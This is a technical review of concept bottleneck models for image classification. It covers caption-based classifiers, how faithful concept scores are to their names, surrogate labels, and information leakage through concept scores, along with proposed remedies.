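
Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, criticise XBM for its access to image features. Their own model, CaBM, gives the classifier nothing but text. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions per image. The prompt lists attributes to cover, such as colour, shape and texture, and discourages naming the object.
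2. A program replaces any class name or name of a broader group with a neutral phrase such as "the object".
3. A text classifier learns to predict the class from the captions. For a new image, it averages its scores over all five.
4. After training, a search through the captions finds the phrases that matter most for each class.

For the last step, the team erases a phrase from a caption and measures how far the score of the true class falls:

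importance = max(0, score with the phrase − score without it).

It groups phrases with similar meanings and adds up their importance over the training captions. The group with the highest total is the class's top concept.

CaBM correctly classified 76.92 percent of the bird images in CUB and 73.90 percent of the images in ImageNet. Its accuracy was 84.23 percent on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower, where the concept-list models in the same comparison scored between 94.40 and 99.23 percent.

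Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction". The classifier receives no pixels, and the captioner is not trained on which words help the classifier, so training cannot produce a code shared between them. The text may still describe things that are not visible. A captioner that recognises a cardinal can write "red crest" even if a branch hides the crest. Deleting the word "cardinal" afterwards does not remove that guess, and the classifier cannot check it against the image.

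### Adding a phrase from the right class

Cagliyan and colleagues tested interventions on images from the 20 classes that CaBM got wrong most often. They added the top concept of the true class to each caption and reran the same classifier.

| Dataset | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 60.6% | 72.8% | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 75.2% | 13.0 |
| CUB | 41.7% | 55.5% | 13.8 |

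The dataset's labels determine the phrases, although the team presents this as human intervention. Every image of a class gets the same phrase, whether or not it is true of that image. If a species' top concept is "yellow throat", the test adds that phrase even when the photograph was taken from behind, and counts a corrected prediction as a success.

The test is also partly circular. A phrase becomes the top concept because erasing it lowers the score of the true class, so adding it should raise that score. The experiment shows that this effect carries over to new images, but not that the classifier understands the phrase or that a user could find it, because choosing the phrase requires knowing the true class. The correct attention maps for TAB had a similar problem, since they revealed whether anything had changed.

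The gains are modest for such a strong hint. On CUB, 58.3 percent of predictions were wrong beforehand, and the phrase reduced the total number of errors by about a quarter. The rest of the caption often outweighed the phrase.

Cagliyan and colleagues report no controls that would distinguish a useful correction from a hint. The simplest control would add a random concept, to measure the effect of any extra phrase. Another would add the top concept of a wrong class. If this shifted predictions towards the wrong class as strongly as the right phrase shifts them towards the right one, the phrase would be working as a label, regardless of the rest of the caption.

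The most useful control would have a person correct errors and omissions in the caption while looking at the photograph, without knowing the class. The person would do this for images the model classified correctly as well as for those it got wrong. A rise in accuracy would then show that better captions lead to better decisions.

### How much detail a description loses

Users can't correct a caption if they don't notice what it left out. Kodathala and Vunnam (2025), in *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck*, tried to measure such losses. They generated 150 images from prompts, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash describe each one, and generated a second image from the description. They compared the two images with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, and SSIM, a measure of how well brightness, contrast and structure match. LPIPS was above 0.5, their threshold for degradation, in 99.3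 percent of pairs, and SSIM was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent.

These figures are weak evidence about the text by itself. An image generator produces different pictures even from the same prompt, and Kodathala and Vunnam did not measure this variation. Both measures also depend on layout. One of their examples describes a white rabbit-like creature with floppy ears and two tiny fangs, surrounded by mushrooms. A second picture could include all of these details and still score badly because the creature is slightly to the left. The sample size is also uncertain, because no whole number of pairs out of 150 rounds to 91.5 percent. All the reported shares would fit 141 pairs.

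*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) includes a comparison that this study lacks. Images regenerated from exhaustive captions were consistently more similar to their originals than to unrelated images. The captions therefore preserved some of the content, though this test is easy to pass.

Questions about the image give a better measure. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. Models answered the questions from the images and then described the images, and a text-only model answered from the descriptions. GPT-5 got close to 98 percent right from the images, and the text-only model scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's descriptions. For open models, the loss ranged from 11 to 32 points. Some of the loss may come from the text-only model rather than the descriptions, since a different model answered from the images.

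With GPT-5's descriptions, the loss was about 5 points for shopping pages, 11 for everyday photographs and 14 for scenes that a robot might face. Increasing the average length of the text from 21 words to 317 raised scores by 33.8 points, but increasing it further to 471 added only 0.35. Listing the wanted attributes in the prompt lowered scores, because models filled in the list like a form. GPT-5 scored 83.2 with such a list and 89.8 with a simple request for a long caption. CaBM's prompt also contains a list of attributes, although the list is adapted to each dataset.

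A classifier needs only the details that separate its classes, but a general caption can omit them. In an example from *RAVEN* (2026), a paper on robot memory, a photograph of chicken thighs may be captioned "meat in a refrigerator", and a later search for chicken thighs then fails.

### Text or a fixed list of concepts

Written text can mention details missing from a predefined concept list, such as a broken wing or an unusual background. It is also easy to edit, since a user can add "large waves" without searching hundreds of entries for the right one. Accuracy on CUB is no longer a strong argument against text, because XBM's text-only version with LLaVA reached 82.33 percent, close to V2C-CBM's 83.0 percent. However, V2C-CBM's phrases exclude class names.

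A list has the advantage of covering every concept for every image. A score of 0.1 for "yellow belly" means that the model evaluated that concept and detected little sign of it. If a caption doesn't mention the belly, the belly may be another colour, hidden, or just left out of the description. Experts may also need a fixed vocabulary, and Yamaguchi and Nishida acknowledge that XBM can't explain its decisions in user-defined concepts.

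The influence of a phrase is also harder to determine. Measuring it requires erasing the phrase and running the classifier again, and the result depends on the surrounding words. XBM provides attention scores as a shortcut. For the flycatcher, the scores were 0.39 for the phrase about the small green and yellow bird and 0.32 for the one about the leaves on the side. These scores don't establish how much each phrase affected the decision, as the experiments with TAB's control model showed for attention weights in general.

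If the leaves do matter, it may be because flycatchers often sit near leaves, or because training has turned "on the side" into a code for certain species, which would be a form of leakage. Such a code could develop because XBM trains its writer and reader together, and distillation keeps the text close to normal English but still leaves many choices of wording open. A frozen reader makes this harder. In *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), for instance, a captioner learns to write for a text-only model that does not change. *CapRL* (2025) similarly rewards captions from which a separate language model can answer questions.

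CaBM's captioner is frozen, so training can't teach it to invent a code, but the classifier can still learn from habits of phrasing. Paraphrasing the captions would test for this in both models. If the predictions changed, the classifier would be using something in the wording besides what it describes to a reader.

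## Do the concept scores mean what their names say?

A concept layer can support accurate predictions even if its concepts mean nothing. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the learned concept directions in a bottleneck layer with random vectors scaled to length 1. They then trained only the final classifier on the resulting scores, using CUB, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of drawn shapes. As they added random scores, accuracy approached that of the backbone without a bottleneck. Post-hoc, label-free and VLG-CBM layers with real concepts did only slightly better than random layers of the same size.

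### Why random scores work

Suppose a backbone describes an image with two features, 1 and 2. A concept layer turns them into their sum, 3, and their difference, −1, and someone names these scores "striped chest" and "yellow belly". The original features are easy to recover:

- First feature: (3 + (−1)) / 2 = 1
- Second feature: (3 − (−1)) / 2 = 2

The final classifier can use the scores directly, without a separate step to recover the original features. If an ordinary classifier computes 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 from the features, a classifier with weights of 3 and 1 gets the same result from the scores, since 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8. The two classifiers agree on every other image too. A user would read that the striped chest contributed 9 points, although the score has nothing to do with stripes.

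Srivastava and colleagues calculated how much a layer loses when it has fewer random scores than the backbone has features. For k scores, d features and a linear classifier with weights w, the average squared error of the best imitation is at most

v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d,

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 128 random scores lower this limit by a quarter, 256 halve it, and 512 bring it to zero.

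Even fewer scores may be enough. By the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, multiplying a set of points by a random matrix will, with high probability, nearly preserve the distances between them if the result has enough dimensions. Images that the backbone places far apart therefore stay far apart in the random scores. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a version of the lemma for points on a smooth m-dimensional surface within the feature space. The number of scores needed grows in proportion to m, but only with the logarithm of d.

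In the example above, suppose the second feature is always twice the first. The features of all images then lie on a line, so m is 1, and the sum alone is enough to recover both features, because a sum of 3 can only come from the features 1 and 2. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that m random scores almost surely allow exact recovery on any flat m-dimensional surface through the origin. On a curved surface, the final classifier may have to be more complex than the weighted sum that most concept layers use. The argument also assumes that a backbone's features lie on or near such a surface. Experiments support this assumption for common datasets, but it need not hold for all datasets.

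### Limiting the number of concepts per class

Srivastava and colleagues proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC) to address this problem. Comparing models at the same low NEC limits how many scores each class can use on average, which makes it harder for random scores to succeed. In the example, a classifier that can use only the sum cannot tell the features (1, 2) from (2, 1), since both add up to 3. A score that does measure a striped chest is useful even without other scores.

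A shorter concept list would also limit the information, and the earlier method LM4CV takes this approach. Srivastava and colleagues object that a short list may leave out important concepts, and that LM4CV's classifier uses the whole list for every decision. Their own classifier is sparse, so the list can be long while each class uses only a few concepts. Even on the scene dataset Places365, only about 0.2 percent of its weights are non-zero.

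However, a low NEC does not show that any score matches its name. The formula above applies to a classifier that uses all k random scores, whereas a sparse classifier can use only the five most useful of hundreds, with a different five for each class. A single score can also identify a class by itself if the labels used to train it did so, as in De Santis and colleagues' test of VLG-CBM with random words. Debole and colleagues add that the number of non-zero weights depends partly on how the final classifier was trained, which does not affect the quality of the scores.

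### Concept examples from another domain

Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore examine the scores directly. They call a layer faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on the task's images. This differs from the faithfulness of an explanation, because a classifier may rely on a score that has the wrong name. They identify two reasons why scores fail to match the true concepts.

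One reason a concept score may not match its name is that the examples used to teach the concept come from a different kind of image. A post-hoc model may learn "striped" from Broden, a general collection of labelled images, and then apply it to birds. The backbone may represent striped fabric and striped feathers differently, so a boundary that separates striped from plain fabric may classify many striped birds as plain.

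Schmalwasser and colleagues use a known result about such shifts:

error on the task ≤ error on the examples + D/2 + two smaller terms.

D measures how different the two sets of images look to the backbone. The smaller terms account for limited data and for the error of the best single rule for both sets. To estimate D, the team trains a simple classifier to tell from the features which set an image belongs to. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction e of cases, D is about 2 × (1 − 2e). This estimate ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess (e = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no errors.

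Calculating D is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task's images. On the drawn shapes, D had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual loss in concept accuracy between domains. In a test with CUB and Broden, where the team matched concepts such as "bill" and "beak", the correlation was above 0.85. D is better for comparing sources of examples than for guaranteeing quality, because when D is 2, the formula's upper limit on the error is 100 percent or more.

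### Random and systematic label errors

Surrogate labels avoid this shift because they describe the task's own images, but some are wrong. Whether these mistakes do harm depends on their pattern as well as their number.

Suppose 100 of 200 objects are striped, and someone flips a quarter of the labels at random, so that 75 striped objects and 25 plain ones have the label "striped". Nothing in the images predicts which labels are wrong, so the layer learns a score of about 0.75 for striped objects and 0.25 for plain ones. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies all 200 objects correctly despite being trained on 50 wrong labels.

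Now suppose a labelling model misses stripes on red objects, and 25 of the striped objects are red. Only 25 labels are wrong, half as many as before. But the backbone's features contain the colour, so the layer can learn the mistake along with the concept and give red striped objects a low stripe score.

Schmalwasser and colleagues express this as a condition. Let δ be the surrogate label minus the true label, and f one of the backbone's features. If the average of δ × f is zero for every concept and every feature, training on the surrogate labels produces the same layer as training on the true ones. Random flips don't meet this condition exactly, since the wrong labels are too high for plain objects and too low for striped ones. As the example shows, these errors only move the scores closer together and leave them on the correct sides of the cut-off.

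Based on this analysis, the team proposes measuring the average size of the label errors and their correlation with the backbone's features. Scores are at risk if both are high. Unlike D, these measures require true labels for at least some of the task's images.

### A fixed rule for reading the scores

To measure the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a dataset of computer-drawn objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The objects belong to 36 classes, so guessing is right about 3 percent of the time. They attached two classifiers to each concept layer, one at a time. One was trained on the layer's scores in the usual way. The other was a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the correct class. It uses each score as a measure of the concept it is named after, much as a reader would.

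| What the concept layer learned from | Concepts right | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Images of several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Images from another domain | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, 25% of labels flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
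| CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifiers score 99 to 100 percent in every row, so their accuracy doesn't show how the layers differ. The random flips did almost no harm, as the theory predicts. With concept examples from another domain, the fixed rule got only 21 percent right, and with labels from the object detector Grounding DINO it was barely better than guessing.

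A layer can get 85 percent of the concepts right and only 4 percent of the classes because most concepts are absent from any one object. Suppose the 36 classes combine four colours, three shapes and three textures, ten concepts in all. Each object has three of them, so a layer that always answers "no" is right about seven concepts out of ten but can't identify any object. A layer that is 85 percent accurate makes an average of 1.5 mistakes per object, and one mistake can be enough to get the class wrong. Grounding DINO labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but often failed to detect other concepts. A layer that recognises blue triangles but no textures can't tell a striped blue triangle from a plain one.

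The CLIP labels produced the opposite pattern, with fewer correct concepts but far more correct classes. The likely reason is that a yes-or-no test depends on the cut-off, while picking the highest score depends only on the order of the scores. If a red object scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.7 for "blue", a cut-off of 0.5 wrongly counts it as blue too, but "red" still has the highest score. This would also explain how one layer in the table gets 70 percent of concepts right but 99 percent of classes.

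The team's other measures are no better at identifying the worst layer. The average correlation between label errors and features was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. On this basis, Schmalwasser and colleagues prefer Grounding DINO as the source of labels, although its layer did far worse than the other two under the fixed rule. They also compared the direction of each learned concept with the one learned from true labels. The cosine similarity was 0.02 for both the Grounding DINO layer and the layer with random flips, even though the latter got 98 percent of the concepts right. The fixed rule is the most informative test in the study, but nobody can write down such a rule for most real tasks.

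The result for Grounding DINO is weak evidence about its labels for photographs, because the detector learned from natural images, while Elements consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The team attributes the missed concepts to this difference. For CUB, the team reports no result with a fixed rule, but it compared surrogate labels with human ones for 50 bird concepts and found errors that correlated with the backbone's features for CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO. Randomly flipping 40 percent of the labels produced no more significant correlations than expected by chance.

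### Scores for faces and birds

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole and colleagues gave every model the same human-defined concepts so they could compare each score with a human label. They used 112 concepts for the bird photographs in CUB and 39 for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA task is to predict the person's recorded gender from attributes such as "wearing lipstick". The third dataset, Shapes3d, has 42 concepts for images of rendered objects, and the task is to detect a red pill.

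They first checked the surrogate labels. In the table, precision is the share of a model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true cases it found, both averaged over the concepts.

| Source of labels | CelebA: precision, recall | CUB: precision, recall | Shapes3d: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% | 18%, 64% |
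| LLaVA | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% | 13%, 13% |

Some of these figures overstate how well the models recognize concepts. An appendix by Debole and colleagues shows that the prompt for LLaVA names the image's class before asking about a concept, so LLaVA could answer from what it knows about cardinals, for example, without finding the feature in the photograph. For CLIP, the team trained a separate classifier for each concept on CLIP's features, so the result doesn't measure the similarity scores that concept layers use. Even with this help, the labels for faces were often wrong.

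The team then measured the finished models using the ROC area, the probability that an image with a concept gets a higher score than an image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The study reports values as low as 0.17, which would be much worse than chance. For VLG-CBM on Shapes3d it reports 0.24, but *Concepts Worth Having*, a follow-up by the same group (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), reports 0.68. Most other results for these models are nearly identical in the two papers, so the ROC areas in the first are probably mislabelled or wrong, and the next table uses those from the follow-up. The class score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

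| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | ROC area of concepts | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Human concept labels | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | LaBo | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| CelebA | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| CUB | Human concept labels | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| CUB | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| CUB | Label-free | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
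| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.61 |

On the faces, the three models without human concept labels predicted gender slightly better than the model with them, although their concepts were much less accurate. On the birds, the label-free model almost matched the human-labelled one, although its scores ranked the concepts slightly worse than guessing. VLG-CBM had far better concept scores than the label-free model but named fewer birds correctly, so choosing between the two by class accuracy would favour the label-free model, whose explanations are nearly meaningless.

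Disentanglement measures whether each score carries information about one concept only. The team trains a second model to predict the true concepts from the scores and records how much it relies on score i for concept j. Dividing these values by their total for score i gives shares P that add up to 1, and the result for that score is

1 + (sum of P × log P), with logarithms to base k for k concepts.

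A concept score gets 1 if it is useful for only one concept and 0 if it is equally useful for all of them. With two concepts, a 0.9 to 0.1 split in usefulness gives 0.53. In the CelebA models that use CLIP, "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" were the most mixed. In VLG-CBM, "gray hair" and "pale skin" stood out as mixed.

Some concepts, such as make-up and lipstick, go together in reality, so a perfect layer would not always reach 1. Debole and colleagues therefore also calculate an impurity score, which measures only how much the relations between the concept scores differ from the relations between the human labels. The best possible impurity score is 0. The models with human labels scored 0.08 to 0.13 on the three datasets, and the models without them scored 0.10 to 0.20.

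Human labels are also imperfect. People disagree about some of the labels in CelebA, such as "attractive", "young" and "big nose", so part of the mismatch on faces may come from subjective labels rather than the model.

A fixed list also hides a problem that users would meet in practice, where language models normally write the concepts. Debole and colleagues found that the original bird lists contain phrases that no score computed from an image could measure. The label-free list includes "a Mohs hardness of 10". The VLG-CBM list includes "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud caw", even though a detector had to find each of its concepts in a training image. The original lists are also much longer, with between 370 and more than 2,000 concepts. With only the 112 human-defined concepts, the models named fewer birds correctly than in their original papers. The team suspects that a longer list carries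 more information about the class, as would be expected from the mathematics of random scores, whatever the concepts are called.

### Repairing the scores with a few hundred images

*Concepts Worth Having* offers a remedy, VH-CBM, that needs much less human work than labelling every image. It relies on the observation that CLIP often places similar images close together even when its score for a particular concept is wrong. People label the concepts in a small set of images, and the method passes these labels on to nearby images.

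It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown value from known values at similar points. The similarity of two images at distance r in the feature space is

α² × exp(−r² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are learned from the data. If both are 1, an image at distance 1 has a similarity of 0.61 and one at distance 3 has 0.01, so close neighbours count far more. The model also reports how uncertain each estimate is. The team started with 40 labelled images and added 60 more in each of five rounds, letting the method choose the concepts it was least certain about. A weighted sum of the resulting scores predicts the class.

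The table gives the F1 of the concepts after 340 images. The skin lesion dataset is new in this study.

| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best model without human concept labels | Ordinary concept model, same share | VH-CBM with CLIP | VH-CBM with DINOv3 | Ordinary concept model, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
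| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For the birds, this takes at most 340 × 112 = 38,080 human labels, against about 538,000 for the whole training set. VH-CBM improved the concepts on all four datasets without sacrificing class accuracy. On CUB, its class F1 was 0.80 with CLIP and 0.88 with DINOv3, compared with 0.69 for the ordinary model with all labels. Its concept scores are also better calibrated. A concept with a score of 0.8 is present in about 80 percent of cases, so a user can take a middling score as a sign of real uncertainty. The calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for the three models without human labels.

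The fairest comparison is with an ordinary concept model that had the same few labels, and VH-CBM with CLIP beat that model by 0.09 to 0.14. Much of this lead probably comes from the pretrained features. On the faces and the skin lesions, a linear classifier on the same DINOv3 features did as well as VH-CBM or slightly better, so the Gaussian process contributed little to accuracy there. The lesion dataset is also an odd test of concepts, because its seven "concepts" are diagnoses and the task is to say whether the lesion is malignant, which follows almost directly from the diagnosis.

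VH-CBM's improvement was least complete on the faces, where its disentanglement was 0.40 with CLIP and 0.43 with DINOv3, compared with 0.22 to 0.29 for the models without human labels and 0.75 with full labelling. Many of its concept scores must still respond to several attributes at once.

The way VH-CBM spreads the labels may add to this. It compares whole images, and it has 340 labelled photographs, fewer than two for each of the 200 bird species. A new photograph that resembles a labelled one will tend to get the same scores, including the score for a red crest, even if a branch hides the crest. Such cases would barely change the agreement with human labels, which is averaged over thousands of images. Detecting them requires a test like the one Kazmierczak and colleagues ran on CLIP, which compares images of one class with the concept visible and hidden. Debole and colleagues report no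 such test for VH-CBM.

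## Does hidden information pass through the concept scores?

Suppose a model gives nearly all red birds of species A a score of 0.83 for "red" and nearly all red birds of species B a score of 0.80. A user reads both scores as "red", but the second decimal place also reveals the species. This problem, called leakage, is separate from that of scores with the wrong meaning, which Schmalwasser and colleagues observed even without leakage. In this example, the score does measure redness, but it also contains information about the species.

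*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts can't distinguish them. But suppose the model scores every cat 0.83 for fur and 0.80 for tail, and every dog 0.80 for fur and 0.83 for tail. With weights of 100 for fur and −100 for tail, the weighted sum is 3 for every cat and −3 for every dog, so the model classifies them all correctly.

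A user sees that the dog in a photograph has fur and raises the fur score from 0.80 to 1.0. The sum becomes 100 − 83 = 17, and the model classifies the dog as a cat. The correction was accurate, but it erased the code that the classifier used.

### Why models leak

Joint training encourages such codes, especially when λ is small, because they can lower the task error much more than they raise the concept error. If a cat has a tail, lowering its "tail" score from 0.83 to 0.80 raises the usual measure of concept error by about 0.04. Telling cats from dogs reliably instead of guessing lowers the task error by up to 0.69.

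Leakage can also occur when the concept network is trained first, without task labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the dataset contained no fours or fives. Both concepts were always false, so a classifier using their true values could only guess, with 50 percent accuracy, while one using the predicted scores reached 69 percent.

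The scores were informative because each one varies with an image's distance from the network's boundary for the concept. Two digits can both be clearly "not a 4" and still lie at different distances from that boundary. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images vary, and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

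Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent facts were true, but the layer had scores for only two of them. When only one of those two is true, the class depends on the third, so even the best possible classifier using their true values has a ROC area of only 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the missing fact, with a ROC area of about 0.75. Adding a third, unlabelled score did not solve the problem, because that score didn't consistently represent the missing fact.

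A third cause is a final classifier that is too simple, according to Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Suppose one species has a beak of medium length and another has either a short beak or a long one. A classifier that uses a weighted sum of the concept scores can't separate the two species by beak length, because the sum can only rise or only fall as the beak score rises. Joint training can get around this by moving the scores of long beaks towards those of short ones, but then the score no longer measures length.

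### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is defined using entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty. If two species are equally common, a person who hasn't seen the bird has 1 bit of uncertainty about its species, and with four equally common species, 2 bits. The mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b, on average. It is zero if a reveals nothing about b.

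The first measure, concept-task leakage (CTL), compares how much the predicted score ĉ and the true concept c each reveal about the class y. The second, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the formulas as

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)),

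ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) × H(ĉⱼ))).

Suppose species A and B are equally common, and 75 percent of A but only 25 percent of B are red. Knowing only whether a bird is red lets someone name its species with 75 percent accuracy, which corresponds to 0.19 bits of information about the species. If the model's "red" score allows 90 percent accuracy, it contains 0.53 bits. The CTL is then (0.53 − 0.19) / 1 = 0.34. For the second measure, suppose red birds are no more likely than others to have stripes. If the "red" and "striped" scores nevertheless share 0.2 bits and each has an entropy of 1 bit, the ICL is 0.2.

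The two measures detect different codes. If both scores in the cat and dog example also rose and fell with the brightness of the photograph, a fur score of 0.83 would reveal little about the animal by itself. Identifying the animal would require comparing the fur score with the tail score. Each score's CTL would be low, but the ICL would be high because the scores move together.

Parisini and colleagues report that their measures strongly predict how models behave under intervention, better than existing alternatives do. This fits the dog example, where overwriting a score destroyed the information hidden in it.

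Debole and colleagues measure hidden information by accuracy instead of bits. They rank the concepts from least to most related to the class, based on the concepts' true values. Starting with the least related, they check whether a classifier is more accurate with the predicted scores for these concepts than with the true values. In their example, a portrait classifier's "young" score encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the classifier predict "male".

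### Rounding the scores

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no before the final classifier receives it. Scores of 0.83 and 0.80 both become 1, so the classifier can't use the difference between them. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts are unrelated to the class. The unrounded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding lowered it to about 50 percent, as expected when the concepts carry no information about the class.

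Rounding removes useful information too. Havasi and colleagues give two reasons why models with yes-or-no concepts are less accurate: the list of concepts is incomplete, and most models predict each concept separately, even when concepts exclude each other. If a model gives an animal a 60 percent chance of having fur and a 40 percent chance of having scales, treating the two as independent implies a 24 percent chance that it has both.

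Their solution to the second problem is to predict the concepts in sequence, so that the answer for "fur" affects the answer for "scales". For the first, they add a side channel, a small set of unnamed yes-or-no values that the model learns for itself. They report that these changes make such models competitive with leaky ones. A user can also turn the side channel off, and a completeness score shows how much the model needs it:

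C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

If the listed concepts provide 1.5 bits about the class, and the concepts and the image together provide 2 bits, C is 1.5/2 = 0.75. The side channel leaves the explanation incomplete, as does any direct path that bypasses the readable scores.

Rounding the scores to yes or no isn't guaranteed to stop leakage either, because ten yes-or-no values have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

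### Penalising everything except the concept

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that training ensures each score contains enough information to predict its concept, but nothing prevents the score from containing more. In the extreme case, the "red" score could encode the entire image and still predict redness perfectly. In statistical terms, the score is sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

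The minimal concept bottleneck model (MCBM) is designed to remove hidden information from the concept scores by also requiring each score to be predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and training penalises the squared distance from the target. For example, if two red birds have scores of 3.4 and 2.6 for "red", each has a squared distance of 0.16. The penalty falls to zero only when both scores are exactly 3, so that the score no longer distinguishes the birds. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, which masks small differences.

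Fixed targets also provide the values to write into the layer during an intervention. In an ordinary model that uses raw scores, certainty that something is red corresponds to an infinite score. Koh and colleagues avoided this by setting a concept to the 95th percentile of the scores to mark it as present and to the 5th to mark it as absent. An MCBM can use values close to 3 and −3 instead.

To test for leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these attributes the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts reveal. The first two datasets in the table contain images of simple objects, and the last contains photographs of animals.

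| Dataset | Hidden information, ordinary concept model | Hidden information, MCBM with strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary concept model | Accuracy, MCBM with strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

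On MPI3D, the task is to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts predict poorly. The ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must therefore have come mostly from hidden information. Two other designs that predict the class from yes-or-no concepts both scored 24.2 percent, which supports this explanation.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it removed only about a twentieth of the hidden information and lowered accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult on varied images. A weak penalty does less harm to accuracy. On CUB, it reduced the hidden information from 3.8 to 3.4 percent, and accuracy was 78.3 percent, slightly above the ordinary model's.

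Concept accuracy does not reveal this leakage. On CUB, accuracy was 96.3 percent for the ordinary model and 95.8 percent for the MCBM with the strong penalty. Intervention can reveal it. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the ordinary model's error, while MCBMs with a weak or medium penalty responded best overall. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, all responded almost identically.

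### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the layer retains the missing information but keeps it apart from the values that a user overwrites. To encourage this, he adds a second task error to training, calculated with every concept set to its true value. The classifier then has to learn to use corrected concepts together with the leaked information.

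He tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts, comparing a leaky model, which had 500 unlabelled values next to its concept scores, with an independently trained model that had none. The leaky model named 73.3 percent of the birds correctly, against 47.6 percent for the other, and it still improved when the concepts were corrected. Its concept scores were almost as good, with a ROC area of 0.937 compared with 0.939.

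The two models also gave weight to similar concepts. For each species, an average of 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights were the same in both. Two models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the leaky model shared only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections.

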